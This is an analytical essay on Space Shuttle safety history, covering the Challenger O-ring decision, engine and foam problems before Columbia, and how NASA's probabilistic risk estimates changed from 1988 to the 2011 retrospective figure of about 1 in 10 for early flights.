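Thiokol asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used sketches and photographs to argue against launching, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. They told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the rings had a threefold erosion margin, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

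Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the joint would fail, and they couldn't. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that no such proof was possible, since five of the joints did hold the next day. If the risk was around 1 in 10, as the later regressions suggested, nobody could have proved that the joint was safe either, so the decision depended on which side had to supply the proof.

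The engineers who opposed the launch also relied on past flights for their limit of 53 degrees. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly within the range of past experience. He objected to going outside it.

Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, didn't tell the programme manager or headquarters about the dispute. Mulloy maintained that it could be handled at his level because Thiokol had settled it and no launch rule had been broken. The launch director said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited any of NASA's safety staff to the conference.

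### Turbine blades and flight software

Feynman looked for a similar history in other parts of the Shuttle and found one in the main engines. Under the original rule, NASA could clear an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run twice that long without failing. Technicians replaced so many parts between runs that NASA had to apply the rule to components instead.

Then the turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA counted time at the usual, slightly lower power as half because it believed that blades lasted about twice as long there. The new rule let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds. Its defenders called this conservative because the old rule would have allowed 1,900 seconds, half the time one turbine had run without a crack.

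Feynman found three mistakes in this argument. First, two other turbines had run at least as long as the successful one and had 17 cracked blades between them. Second, the new limit was the full time after which inspectors had found cracks, instead of half that time. Third, the cracks could have started earlier, because the last inspection without any had been at 1,100 seconds, and some later tests did produce cracks at 1,150 seconds.

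Halving 1,100 would have given a limit of 550 seconds. A 500-second mission at the usual power counted as about 250 seconds, so blades could have flown about two missions under that limit, compared with five and a half under the new rule. Challenger was to finish its last flight with an engine very close to the limit.

NASA also argued that only a broken blade was a failure, since inspectors could find and replace cracked ones before they broke. In American civil aviation, a crack counted as a failure. Feynman conceded that NASA might be right, because three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without any breaking. But he questioned whether anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it. Engineers had also improved the blades, and the new ones had not yet cracked.

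By contrast, programmers checked the orbiter's flight software, which had more than 250,000 lines of code, line by line, then in modules and finally as a complete system. A separate group then tested it as a demanding customer would. If that group found an error, the programmers treated it as very serious and studied how it had happened. This occurred only about six times in all the work on the software.

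In the Shuttle's software testing, an error counted as a failure even if it had never affected a flight. Feynman found no sign there of the gradual self-deception he saw with the boosters and engines.

The comparison is a little unfair to the booster engineers, because programmers can run the same test thousands of times at little cost, whereas a full booster test uses up a motor. But the engine group could also test on the ground, and its standards still slipped. The software group also faced outside pressure, since managers had recently suggested cutting its expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the programme.

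Marshall oversaw the boosters and the engines, while Feynman studied the software at Johnson, so the contrast could partly reflect a difference between the two NASA centers. However, Feynman also found that temperature sensors in the orbiter were still in use 18 months after they began to fail. The software group's testing methods probably mattered more than which center it belonged to.

### Rival explanations

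The Presidential Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to satisfy a major customer. According to Marshall's own history, *Power to Explore*, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The shrinking briefings on flight 51-C and the unreported constraint support this.

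The House Committee on Science and Technology, in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns, but thought the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractors. The joint's problems were widely known and headquarters had received a detailed briefing, but no one proposed grounding the fleet. NASA chose a 27-month repair programme and kept flying.

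The August 1985 briefing is the best evidence for the committee's view. It gave headquarters the history of the damage along with the advice that it was safe to fly, so better communication would have spread that advice too. But headquarters did not hear about the effect of cold, which is what the officials who said they would have stopped the launch were referring to. The committee's explanation therefore fits the years of flying with a bad joint, while the Commission's fits the decision to launch Challenger.

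Both bodies mention outside pressure. The committee found that the goal of 24 flights a year contributed directly to unsafe operations, and it accepted that Congress and the White House had helped create that pressure. Two NASA officials said the 1983 waiver was approved so that STS-6 could fly, though Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

But NASA postponed launches when it had a clear rule. It had called off Challenger's launch on January 27 because of crosswinds, hours before the argument about the O-rings. Schedule pressure seems to have mattered most where there was no written limit and someone had to argue for a delay.

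Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how managers who believed they were following the rules could have come to accept the damage through a series of small steps. She called this process normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage outside their expectations, analysed it, judged it acceptable and recorded that judgement through the official procedure. They then came to expect such damage and judged the next case against this new standard.

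Much of the testimony fits her account. Thiokol's engineers helped write the presentations that called the erosion acceptable, and Russell, who worked on the repair team, wrote the request to close the problem. Mulloy described his waivers as the normal way to handle a constraint, by checking before each flight whether new damage was within past experience. But people also broke rules, since NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager at Johnson, and he never heard about this one.

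William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, put more weight on success. As an organisation keeps succeeding, its managers grow more confident and start to see some precautions as waste. They reduce safety margins to save money or get more out of the system, and continue until something fails. Engineers are trained to favour safety while managers are responsible for efficiency, so they often disagree about how much margin is enough.

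In the Shuttle programme, for example, NASA introduced a lighter booster case in 1983, planned to run the main engines at higher power to lift heavier payloads, and considered cutting the software tests. The O-ring history is a weaker example. NASA raised the leak-test pressure as a precaution, although this may have caused more damage. It also tolerated erosion for reasons other than improving the Shuttle's performance.

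Neither theory explains why NASA accepted the joint before the first flight in 1981. Marshall's engineers called it unacceptable and NASA kept it anyway, when there were no flights to learn from and no in-flight damage to get used to. Success and familiarity can explain why NASA stood by the decision despite later warnings, but the original mistake was an engineering judgement.

### Experiments on near misses

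In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a success. In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had skipped some checks to save time. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either went well, ran into trouble from a design flaw and survived by luck, or failed because of the same flaw. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

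In further studies, participants had to choose between a safer and a riskier option, such as whether to keep driving a Mars rover when bad weather might damage it. People who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than people who did not, and they felt that the risk was lower.

Bayes' theorem justifies lowering one's estimate of the risk a little after a safe outcome. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this explained why people felt safer after near misses, but concluded that people felt safer than the information justified.

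*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. In scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened.

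People divided the same way over flight 51-B. Boisjoly thought the joint had nearly failed, while those who argued for continuing to fly emphasised that the second ring had held and that a better leak test would prevent a repeat.

*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues, looked for ways to counter the bias. People were better at recognising near misses when they thought the project was important and believed that their organisation valued safety. This can't be the whole answer for the Shuttle, since everyone at NASA knew that a crewed launch was important.

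The experiments show that the bias can occur even among people who work in the space industry, but not how much it influenced NASA. A participant reads a short story that makes the role of luck fairly plain, then decides alone with nothing at stake. NASA's engineers argued in groups for years, had test data and a physical theory, and disagreed about whether luck had played any part. Much of this research also comes from the same few authors, so the studies are not fully independent.

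### Foam

The foam strikes that preceded the loss of Columbia have a similar history. Under the Shuttle's requirements, the external tank was not allowed to shed debris that could damage the orbiter. The tank shed such debris on the first flight, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam came off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and the orbiters kept landing safely.

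Managers gradually came to see the damage as something to repair between flights, as engine managers had with cracked blades, even though a 1990 study of the tiles had warned about debris. Columbia's investigators compared this to the handling of the O-rings. In both cases, engineers had taken anomalies that didn't destroy a Shuttle as evidence of a safety margin.

The foam had a longer safe record than the O-rings, at more than 100 flights, but few of those flights involved the most dangerous kind of foam loss. The piece that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank, where investigators could identify foam loss on six earlier flights. The orbiters survived all six, which gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the chance that such a loss would destroy an orbiter.

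On one of those flights, in October 2002, foam from the same area dented a metal ring on a booster. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. They approved that launch, and then Columbia's, before the analysis was finished. They had moved the deadline for the analysis to February 6, 2003, and Columbia broke up on February 1.

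## NASA's risk estimates between Challenger and Columbia

By the time Columbia broke up, NASA had been estimating the Shuttle's failure probability for about 15 years. The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005) reports that the estimate fell from 1 in 50, when flights resumed in September 1988, to 1 in 145, then 1 in 161, and then 1 in 254 in 1998, before rising to 1 in 123 early in the next decade and about 1 in 100 in 2005. All are hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000, but the highest is five times the lowest, and they don't all cover the same part of a flight.

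NASA had avoided such calculations before Challenger, but outside reviewers pressed it to start afterwards. Paté-Cornell and Dillon recount that a National Research Council panel found the earlier figures came almost entirely from judgement, even though NASA had test data and engineering analyses it could have used. Many people at NASA still objected. A full assessment would be expensive, and some wanted to spend the money on strengthening the Shuttle instead, though without an assessment it was hard to know which part to strengthen first.

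Two trial studies, one of the orbiter's auxiliary power units and the other of a system that pressurised the main propulsion system, found several important accident scenarios that NASA's earlier work had not identified. A few of the items on NASA's list of critical items accounted for most of the risk. Parts that NASA ranked as less critical than Criticality 1 could account for as much as 30% of the total.

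The method came partly from NASA. Keisner (2003), in *Reliability Analysis Technique Comparison, as Applied to the Space Shuttle*, traces its main tool, the fault tree, to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which developed it in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. By 1971 NASA and the aircraft manufacturers had fault-tree tools, which nuclear engineers borrowed for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), critics attacked the 1975 study so fiercely that the government disowned its executive summary, and only a major reactor accident restored its reputation. NASA's contractors later used the nuclear regulators' version of the method for the Shuttle.

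### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A hypothetical spacecraft has two power units and needs at least one of them to land. The initiating event is a fuel leak that shuts down one unit, which happens on 1 flight in 50. An event tree then branches at each question that determines the outcome of the flight, in this case whether the fuel catches fire and whether the other unit keeps running. A path through the tree that ends in a loss is called an accident sequence. Its probability is the probability of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

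Suppose the fuel catches fire one time in ten. To find the chance that the other unit then fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The fire could damage the unit (20%), or the unit could fail for reasons of its own (1%). Either cause is enough, so the two meet at an OR gate, where the combined probability is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) = 20.8%.

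If a failure requires both causes, an AND gate joins them, and analysts multiply their probabilities. If two units each have a 1% chance of failing on a flight, the chance that both fail on the same flight for unrelated reasons is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Both formulas assume that the causes are independent.

| Accident sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, fire, other unit fails | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.208 | 1 in 2,400 |
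| Leak, no fire, other unit fails | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 1 in 5,600 |
| No leak, both units fail | 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,200 |
| Total | Sum of the three | 1 in 1,400 |

A single leak can disable both units, so a designer who considered only separate failures would have estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, one-seventh of its true value. The Shuttle's real auxiliary power units had a similar problem. They ran on hydrazine, which can burn or explode, so each extra unit added a backup but also another possible leak.

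The analysts aren't certain that the leak rate is 1 in 50. If it could be three times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 3,400. In a real assessment, they give every uncertain input a range, have a computer calculate the total thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and report the spread of the totals. The spread is usually lopsided, since a risk can turn out several times higher than expected but can't go below zero. A few very high totals pull the mean above the median, either of which could be reported as the "best" estimate.

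### 1 in 78 for Galileo

NASA still had to satisfy the nuclear safety reviewers before it could launch Galileo, which carried plutonium. A new study for the mission, completed in December 1988, gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the chance of losing the Shuttle between launch and releasing the spacecraft. IEEE Spectrum reports a factor-of-two uncertainty, or roughly 1 in 39 to 1 in 156. The analysts nevertheless concluded that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. NASA had argued for years against accident estimates of this size, but accepting one did not prevent it from launching Galileo in October 1989.

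Accounts differ on who made the study. IEEE Spectrum names Planning Research Corporation, while the Los Angeles Times, in its 1996 interview with Shuttle director Bryan O'Connor, credits Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). IEEE Spectrum is probably right, because it published six months after the study was completed and had interviewed the NASA manager whose group commissioned it. O'Connor was comparing the study with one SAIC made in 1995, so someone could easily have confused the two.

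### One study in 1995, four figures

In 1993 NASA commissioned an update of the Galileo study that used Bayes' theorem to add evidence gathered since the original. It then paid for the first attempt at a risk assessment covering every phase of a mission. *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle* (Fragola, Maggio and colleagues, 1995) used a large fault tree with "loss of vehicle" at the top. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give the resulting probability as a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230.

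Other accounts of the same study each give a single figure, either 1 in 131, 1 in 145 or 1 in 248. A table in the National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy*, part of a 1997 report on the danger to the Shuttle from meteoroids and orbital debris, explains all three.

| | Ascent | Re-entry | Whole mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 248 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 145 |
| Mean | 1 in 219 | 1 in 326 | 1 in 131 |

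The table must be right that 1 in 131 is the mean, because the means for ascent and re-entry add up to that figure. The text around the table calls both 1 in 131 and 1 in 145 medians.

O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times that the probability of another catastrophic accident had fallen from 1 in 78 to 1 in 248. The comparison was fair because neither figure included re-entry. But a reader would have taken 1 in 248 as the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. In the same study, that chance was estimated at 1 in 145, which is 70% higher.

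Keisner, a student at Georgia Tech, reproduced the top of SAIC's fault tree. It gives these probabilities of losing the vehicle:

- Main engines: 1 in 338
- Orbiter: 1 in 339
- Solid rocket boosters: 1 in 794
- Landing: 1 in 2,430
- External tank: 1 in 5,200

When he added up the lower branches, he got 1 in 124, or 1 in 110 with more detail for the engines. He took this as a sign of errors in SAIC's work, but he may have counted some failures more than once. One branch of the engine tree has five failures with almost identical probabilities, from 1 in 4,080 to 1 in 3,720, and SAIC's total for the branch equals the largest of them. One would expect this if the five shared an underlying fault, which SAIC's software would count once and a reader adding up the branches would count five times. Either way, 1 in 110 is well within the study's range.

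### What the 1995 study left out

The analysts left out some components and assumed their risk was negligible because they lacked the money to analyse them. They also left out most or all of the risk from meteoroids and orbital debris, small objects that can hit an orbiter at several miles per second. The Shuttle programme later set a limit of 1 in 200 per mission on the risk of losing the vehicle to such an impact. Adding a risk of that size raises the mean estimate for the whole mission from 1 in 131 to 1 in 79.

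NASA chose 1 in 200 as the limit because it was the worst risk that analysts had predicted for any mission up to then, so the limit allowed any predicted risk the programme had already accepted. NASA had similarly used past erosion as the standard for the O-rings. It set a separate limit of 1 in 60 for damage that would force a mission to end early, based on what it thought it could achieve while docked to the Russian space station Mir, but later missions to Mir exceeded that limit. The National Academies found that meteoroids and debris had become the largest single risk the programme allowed, and that NASA had put much less effort into reducing it than into comparable dangers such as engine failure.

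### The tiles and the tank

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had examined another kind of impact in their 1990 study of the heat shield. They estimated that the black tiles on the orbiter's underside accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle. If the total risk was 1 in 131 per flight, the tiles' share would be about 1 in 1,300.

About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so a tile in that group was on average 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. Technicians could not give every tile the same attention before each flight. Unlike NASA's criticality ranks, the risk ranking could show them which tiles to check first.

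Only two tiles had failed in flight by then, and neither failure had damaged the orbiter's skin. One tile had a weak bond. Debris, probably from the insulation on the external tank, had hit the other. NASA managed the tank at Marshall and the tiles at Kennedy, so the people responsible for the insulation did not deal with the damage it caused.

The study had identified the source of the debris that destroyed Columbia and the kind of damage it could do, although the foam hit a carbon panel on the wing's edge instead of a tile. The 1995 analysts knew of the study and reprinted it in volume 5 of *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle*. In their own fault tree, they estimated the risk from failures of the orbiter's thermal protection at 1 in 840. In 2001, two years before the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon again used tank insulation hitting the tiles as their example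 of a danger that analysts could miss by studying each system separately.

NASA was then building a new risk model in a way that made this mistake easy. In July 1996 its administrator had asked for an assessment that the agency's own experts could run and update, partly to decide which upgrades were worth buying. A team at Johnson modelled the orbiter, and a team at Marshall modelled the tank, boosters and main engines. They included some links between the two models, but the first version of the software couldn't build fault trees and didn't properly handle outside events or single causes that disable several parts. The teams also restricted the model to Criticality 1 and 1R items, although the earlier trial studies had found that less critical parts could matter a good deal.

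### Why the estimates fell

| Date | Estimate | Part of the flight covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 1 in 50 | Whole mission |
| December 1988 | 1 in 78 | Launch to release of the payload |
| 1995 | 1 in 248 | Ascent |
| 1995 | 1 in 145 or 1 in 131 | Ascent and re-entry |
| 1998 | 1 in 254 | Not stated |
| Early 2000s | 1 in 123 | Not stated |
| July 2005 | About 1 in 100 | Whole mission |

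The New York Times does not say which phases of flight or hazards the 1998 estimate of 1 in 254 covers. (The figure also circulates as 1 in 234, but the 8% difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty.) It is so close to the 1995 median for ascent that it may also cover ascent alone, in which case most of the apparent improvement from 1 in 145 came from leaving out re-entry. If it covered the whole mission but excluded meteoroids and debris, adding those at the 1 in 200 limit would raise the risk from 1 in 254 to 1 in 112. A change of scope could therefore account for the whole rise to 1 in 123 a few years later, which The New York Times attributes to "more realistic assessments".

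NASA had also made real improvements. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, said the agency had spent $1 billion in recent years on more reliable flight hardware, including redesigned high-pressure pumps for the main engines, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). But if upgrades alone explained the fall from 1 in 78 to 1 in 248 during ascent, they would have removed more than two thirds of the risk in about six years. The much larger redesign after Challenger removed about 40% of the total risk, according to the retrospective estimates. The 1988 study was for a launch the following year, so it should already have accounted for the new booster joints. Some of the fall probably came from differences between the two studies' methods and data.

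The lengthening run of safe flights justified only a small reduction in the estimated risk. Between the two accidents the Shuttle flew 87 times without a loss. Such a run is about twice as likely at a risk of 1 in 254 (71%) as at 1 in 78 (33%). An analyst who started in 1988 with the Galileo study's estimate of 1 in 78, and treated its uncertainty factor of two as a 90% range, should by Bayes' theorem have lowered the estimate only to about 1 in 93 after the 87 safe flights.

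The run of successful flights may have influenced people more than it influenced the calculations. The New York Times links the falling estimates to the agency's returning confidence as well as to its work on the Shuttle. An independent team that had reviewed the programme warned in NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (March 2000) that past success did not rule out problems in how NASA prepared the Shuttle for flight.

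### What Columbia changed

The loss of Columbia could not refute these estimates in the way that the loss of Challenger had refuted the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Even if the risk per flight had been 1 in 254, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in the 88 flights after Challenger would have been 29%. Scientific American's *The Cold Odds against Columbia* calculated that at NASA's stated risk of 1 in 145, at least one loss in 113 flights was slightly more likely than not. The cause of the accident was more informative than the loss itself, because foam damage was only a small part of the 1995 model.

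On the day Discovery was due to make the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a NASA spokesman gave a provisional estimate of about 1 in 100. He said the figure had risen "because we have a better understanding" of the vehicle. NASA's formal model put the risk higher. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives a mean of 1 in 67 for the version presented in 2006, with a 90% range from 1 in 45 to 1 in 100. The spokesman's figure was at the optimistic end of that range. He may have been allowing for safety improvements made since the accident, which that version did not yet include.

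Comparing this model with the 1995 study shows where the extra risk came from.

| Phase in which the Shuttle is lost | 1995 study | Model presented in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 1 in 219 | 1 in 270 |
| Orbit | No separate figure | 1 in 909 |
| Re-entry | 1 in 326 | 1 in 100 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 131 | 1 in 67 |

The estimated risk of losing the Shuttle during ascent had fallen slightly, while the risk during re-entry had more than tripled. Much of the re-entry risk came from problems that began earlier in the flight. In the 2006 version, problems that started during ascent accounted for 54% of the total risk, but losses during ascent accounted for only 25%. Columbia, for example, was damaged during ascent and lost on re-entry. The ascent risk in the same model could therefore be 1 in 122 if classified by when the problem started, or 1 in 270 if classified by when the loss occurred.

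The two largest dangers in the new model were debris striking the heat shield during ascent, at 1 in 250, and meteoroids or orbital debris, at 1 in 320. Without them, the total would fall from 1 in 67 to 1 in 128, almost the same as the 1995 mean of 1 in 131. Most of the difference between the two studies' totals came from impacts that the earlier analysts had left out or thought much less dangerous. The match is partly coincidental, since the 1995 study did include some heat shield failures and analysts had since revised many other numbers. The actual risk may also have risen, because a change in how workers applied the foam had caused more of it to hit the orbiter.

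Before 1995, NASA's meteoroid analysts assumed that any hole through the underside of the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge would be fatal. NASA and the orbiter's manufacturer then studied which holes an orbiter could survive, and the National Academies welcomed the less pessimistic estimates that followed. After Columbia, NASA reassessed the panels' strength. Hamlin and colleagues write that this would have roughly doubled the estimated meteoroid risk if crews had not gained ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or wait for rescue. With those measures and less foam coming off the tank, the 2009 estimate for the whole mission was 1 in 85, close to the 1 in 90 that Hamlin later calculated for STS-133.

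## The 2011 assessment that put early flights near 1 in 10

NASA's 2009 risk model represented the Shuttle late in its career, with redesigned booster joints, better engines and ways to inspect the heat shield in orbit. Teri Hamlin, an analyst at the Johnson Space Center, and three colleagues used a slightly later version to estimate the risk of earlier flights. In 2011, they published an estimate of about 1 in 10 for the flights before Challenger's loss, ten times the working engineers' figure.

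### Undoing the repairs

By 2009 almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers had contributed to the model, according to Hamlin and colleagues. It covered a typical 11.4-day mission, from liftoff until the wheels stopped on the runway. It left out spacewalks, work on the ground and hazards from the cargo.

For the 2011 study, Hamlin's team picked 14 flights at which the Shuttle's history or a major redesign might have changed the risk. For each one, they put the design of the time back into the model and recalculated the total risk, while keeping everything that 30 years of flying had taught NASA about how the parts could fail. For example, the chance that a booster motor fails catastrophically on a flight is 1 in 1,500 in the model of the late Shuttle, but 1 in 25 with the joint that Challenger flew.

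Matsumura, Haftka and Kim, in *Effectiveness of Accident Investigations of the Space Shuttle for Safety Improvement*, reprint the ten largest risks from Hamlin's paper just before and after each accident. These are the main ones:

| Cause of loss | Challenger's last flight, 1986 | Next flight, 1988 | Before Columbia, 2002 | After Columbia, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris hitting the heat shield during the climb | 1 in 22 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 600 |
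| Booster motor | 1 in 25 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Meteoroids and orbital debris | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 200 |
| Main engine breaking up | 1 in 190 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 610 | 1 in 610 |
| Flight software error during the climb | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 4,400 |
| All ten largest risks | 1 in 10.4 | 1 in 17.5 | 1 in 57.4 | 1 in 94.1 |

By these estimates, the O-rings were the second largest danger to Challenger's crew. Debris strikes during ascent, one of which led to Columbia's loss 17 years later, were slightly more likely to kill them. Together, the two account for about 86% of the total estimated risk.

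Repairing the boosters therefore still left the Shuttle very dangerous. Matsumura and his co-authors calculated the chance of losing a given orbiter over its remaining 27 or so flights. Fixing only the boosters lowered that chance from 94% to 81%.

The 1 in 10 estimate is also for a typical mission of the 1986 Shuttle, so it doesn't account for the cold on the morning of January 28. If the cold raised the risk from the field joints alone to 11%, as the regression analyses suggest, the total risk for that launch was closer to 1 in 6.

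### 1 in 9 and 1 in 12

Most people first heard of this work from *Florida Today* in February 2011. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes the newspaper's report, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The paper that Hamlin's team presented in September puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 from the fifth flight onwards.

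The newspaper was probably describing an earlier version of the calculation. Westgard noted at the time that NASA would not release the full study until later in the year. The newspaper also reported that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since 1981, which matches a fall in risk from 1 in 9 to 1 in 90. A fall from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90 is a seven-and-a-half-fold improvement, and Hamlin's abstract describes the improvement as "almost an order of magnitude".

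The ejection seats may explain part of the difference. In the published version, Hamlin's team allowed for the chance that the seats would save the two-man crews of the first four flights. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes an entry of 1 in 240 for an engine breaking up on the first flight and the seats then failing to save the crew. By 1986, without seats, the estimate for the same engine failure was 1 in 190. If the engines were equally dangerous on both flights, the seats would have saved the crew in only about a fifth of such failures. The February version may have left out the seats, which would have raised its risk estimate for the first flights, but this is a guess.

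The discrepancy barely affects the overall picture. The newspaper's figures imply 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights and the published ones imply 2.4.

### A risk that moved in steps

| Flight | Estimated risk | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| STS-1, 1981 | 1 in 12 | |
| STS-5 to 51-L, 1982 to January 1986 | 1 in 10 | +20% |
| STS-26, September 1988 | 1 in 17 | −41% |
| STS-29, March 1989 | 1 in 36 | −53% |
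| STS-49, 1992 | 1 in 37 | −3% |
| STS-77, 1996 | 1 in 38 | −3% |
| STS-86 and STS-89, 1997 to 1998 | 1 in 21 | +81% |
| STS-103 and STS-110, 1999 to 2002 | 1 in 47 | −55% |
| STS-114, 2005 | 1 in 73 | −36% |
| STS-133, 2011 | 1 in 90 | −19% |

(The estimates are those that Matsumura and colleagues reprint from Hamlin. Their table calls the 96th and 109th flights STS-96 and STS-109, but those flights were STS-103 and STS-110, as Benjamin and colleagues have it.)

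Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with the problems that caused most of it. This differs from the pattern engineers often expect, in which the risk of a new machine falls a little with every use, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve to Hamlin's results, in which the risk halves about every 40 flights. The curve is convenient for comparing the Shuttle with other rockets, but it obscures how the risk changed. At the 87th flight, the curve gives a risk of 1 in 37, while Hamlin's estimate is 1 in 21. The curve also suggests that flying makes a vehicle safer, but Hamlin estimated that the Shuttle was no safer after 24 landings than at the start.

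Her abstract says the risk improved significantly only after events such as the two accidents. The table partly supports this. The redesign after Challenger produced the largest absolute fall, from 10% per flight to about 6%. But the two largest proportional falls came in early 1989 and between 1998 and 1999, and neither followed an accident.

The drop in 1989 must have come from a lower debris risk, because the estimate fell by about three percentage points between STS-26 and STS-29, and the other nine large risks on STS-26 add up to little more than one. The only flight between those two was STS-27, in December 1988. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists its heat shield damage as the most severe up to then, though the crew returned safely. NASA probably cut the risk by more than half because of that near miss, and so learned more from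 it than from the O-ring near misses.

Debris also explains the rise in 1997. Under a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, and more foam then came off and hit the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues date the change to STS-88, in December 1998, but their chart shows the higher risk from STS-86, in September 1997. By the end of 1999 the estimate had fallen again. The drop was larger than all the other large risks combined, so most of it must also have come from debris.

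Meanwhile, NASA kept improving the main engines. NASA (2013) lists redesigned versions that first flew in 1995, 1998 and 2001. Between 1988 and 2002, the estimated risk of an engine breaking up fell by half, but this lowered the total estimated risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. The 1995 engine had a new oxygen pump and a new powerhead, and the estimated risk for the whole Shuttle went from 1 in 37 to 1 in 38.

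After Columbia, the chance of losing a Shuttle to debris fell by almost 80%. The average number of hits larger than an inch on the orbiter's underside fell by only about a third, from 23 per flight to 15 (NASA 2009). Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of the improvement in their 2009 model to the reduction in foam loss and half to the new possibility of finding damage in orbit and repairing it or rescuing the crew.

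In a 2013 article, Hamlin attributed some of the increases in risk to deliberate choices, such as disabling the ejection seats, and others to events outside the programme. She classed the increase from the last engine upgrade as unintended. The overall estimate was 1 in 47 both before and after that upgrade, so the increase was either small or offset by something else.

### What an assessment at the time would have found

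Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett asked how much of the risk on early flights could have been calculated in advance. Hamlin's model includes what was learned from both accidents, so to remove that knowledge they replaced the early probabilities for booster failure and debris with those for late flights, about 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 940. This lowers the risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. They call the remaining part known risk, and the part they removed unknown or underappreciated risk.

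Just before Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, the total risk was about five times the known risk, so a thorough risk assessment would have given about 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, the total risk was about three times the known risk, which implies an assessment of about 1 in 63.

The ten risks above allow a rough check of the factor of five. Substituting the late values for boosters and debris gives a risk of 1 in 63 for Challenger's last flight, about six times lower than the full total. Including the small risks outside the top ten, which the two accidents did not affect, brings the ratio down towards five.

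The size of the factor depends on which risks are counted as known. Benjamin and colleagues treat almost the whole booster risk as underappreciated, although the Teledyne study had put it at 1 in 35 per launch in 1983. A 1986 assessment using that figure would have given a total of about 1 in 21, and the real risk would have been only about twice as high. They count meteoroids and orbital debris as known, at 1 in 190, although NASA's analysts were still leaving out most of that risk in 1995. If that risk is not counted as known, the factor rises from five to almost seven.

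NASA's actual assessments were further off than these factors suggest. For the mid-1990s, the retrospective estimate is 1 in 38, while the 1995 study gave a mean of 1 in 131, less than a third as high. For 1998, the retrospective estimate is 1 in 21, and Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA's own estimate was 1 in 234. The two differ by a factor of 11, though NASA's figure may have covered only the climb.

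Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same ratio in other machines.

| System | Early risk compared with the known part |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About the same |
| Atlas rocket | 3 times |
| US Army equipment, such as helicopters and radar | 3 times |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Space Shuttle | 5 times |
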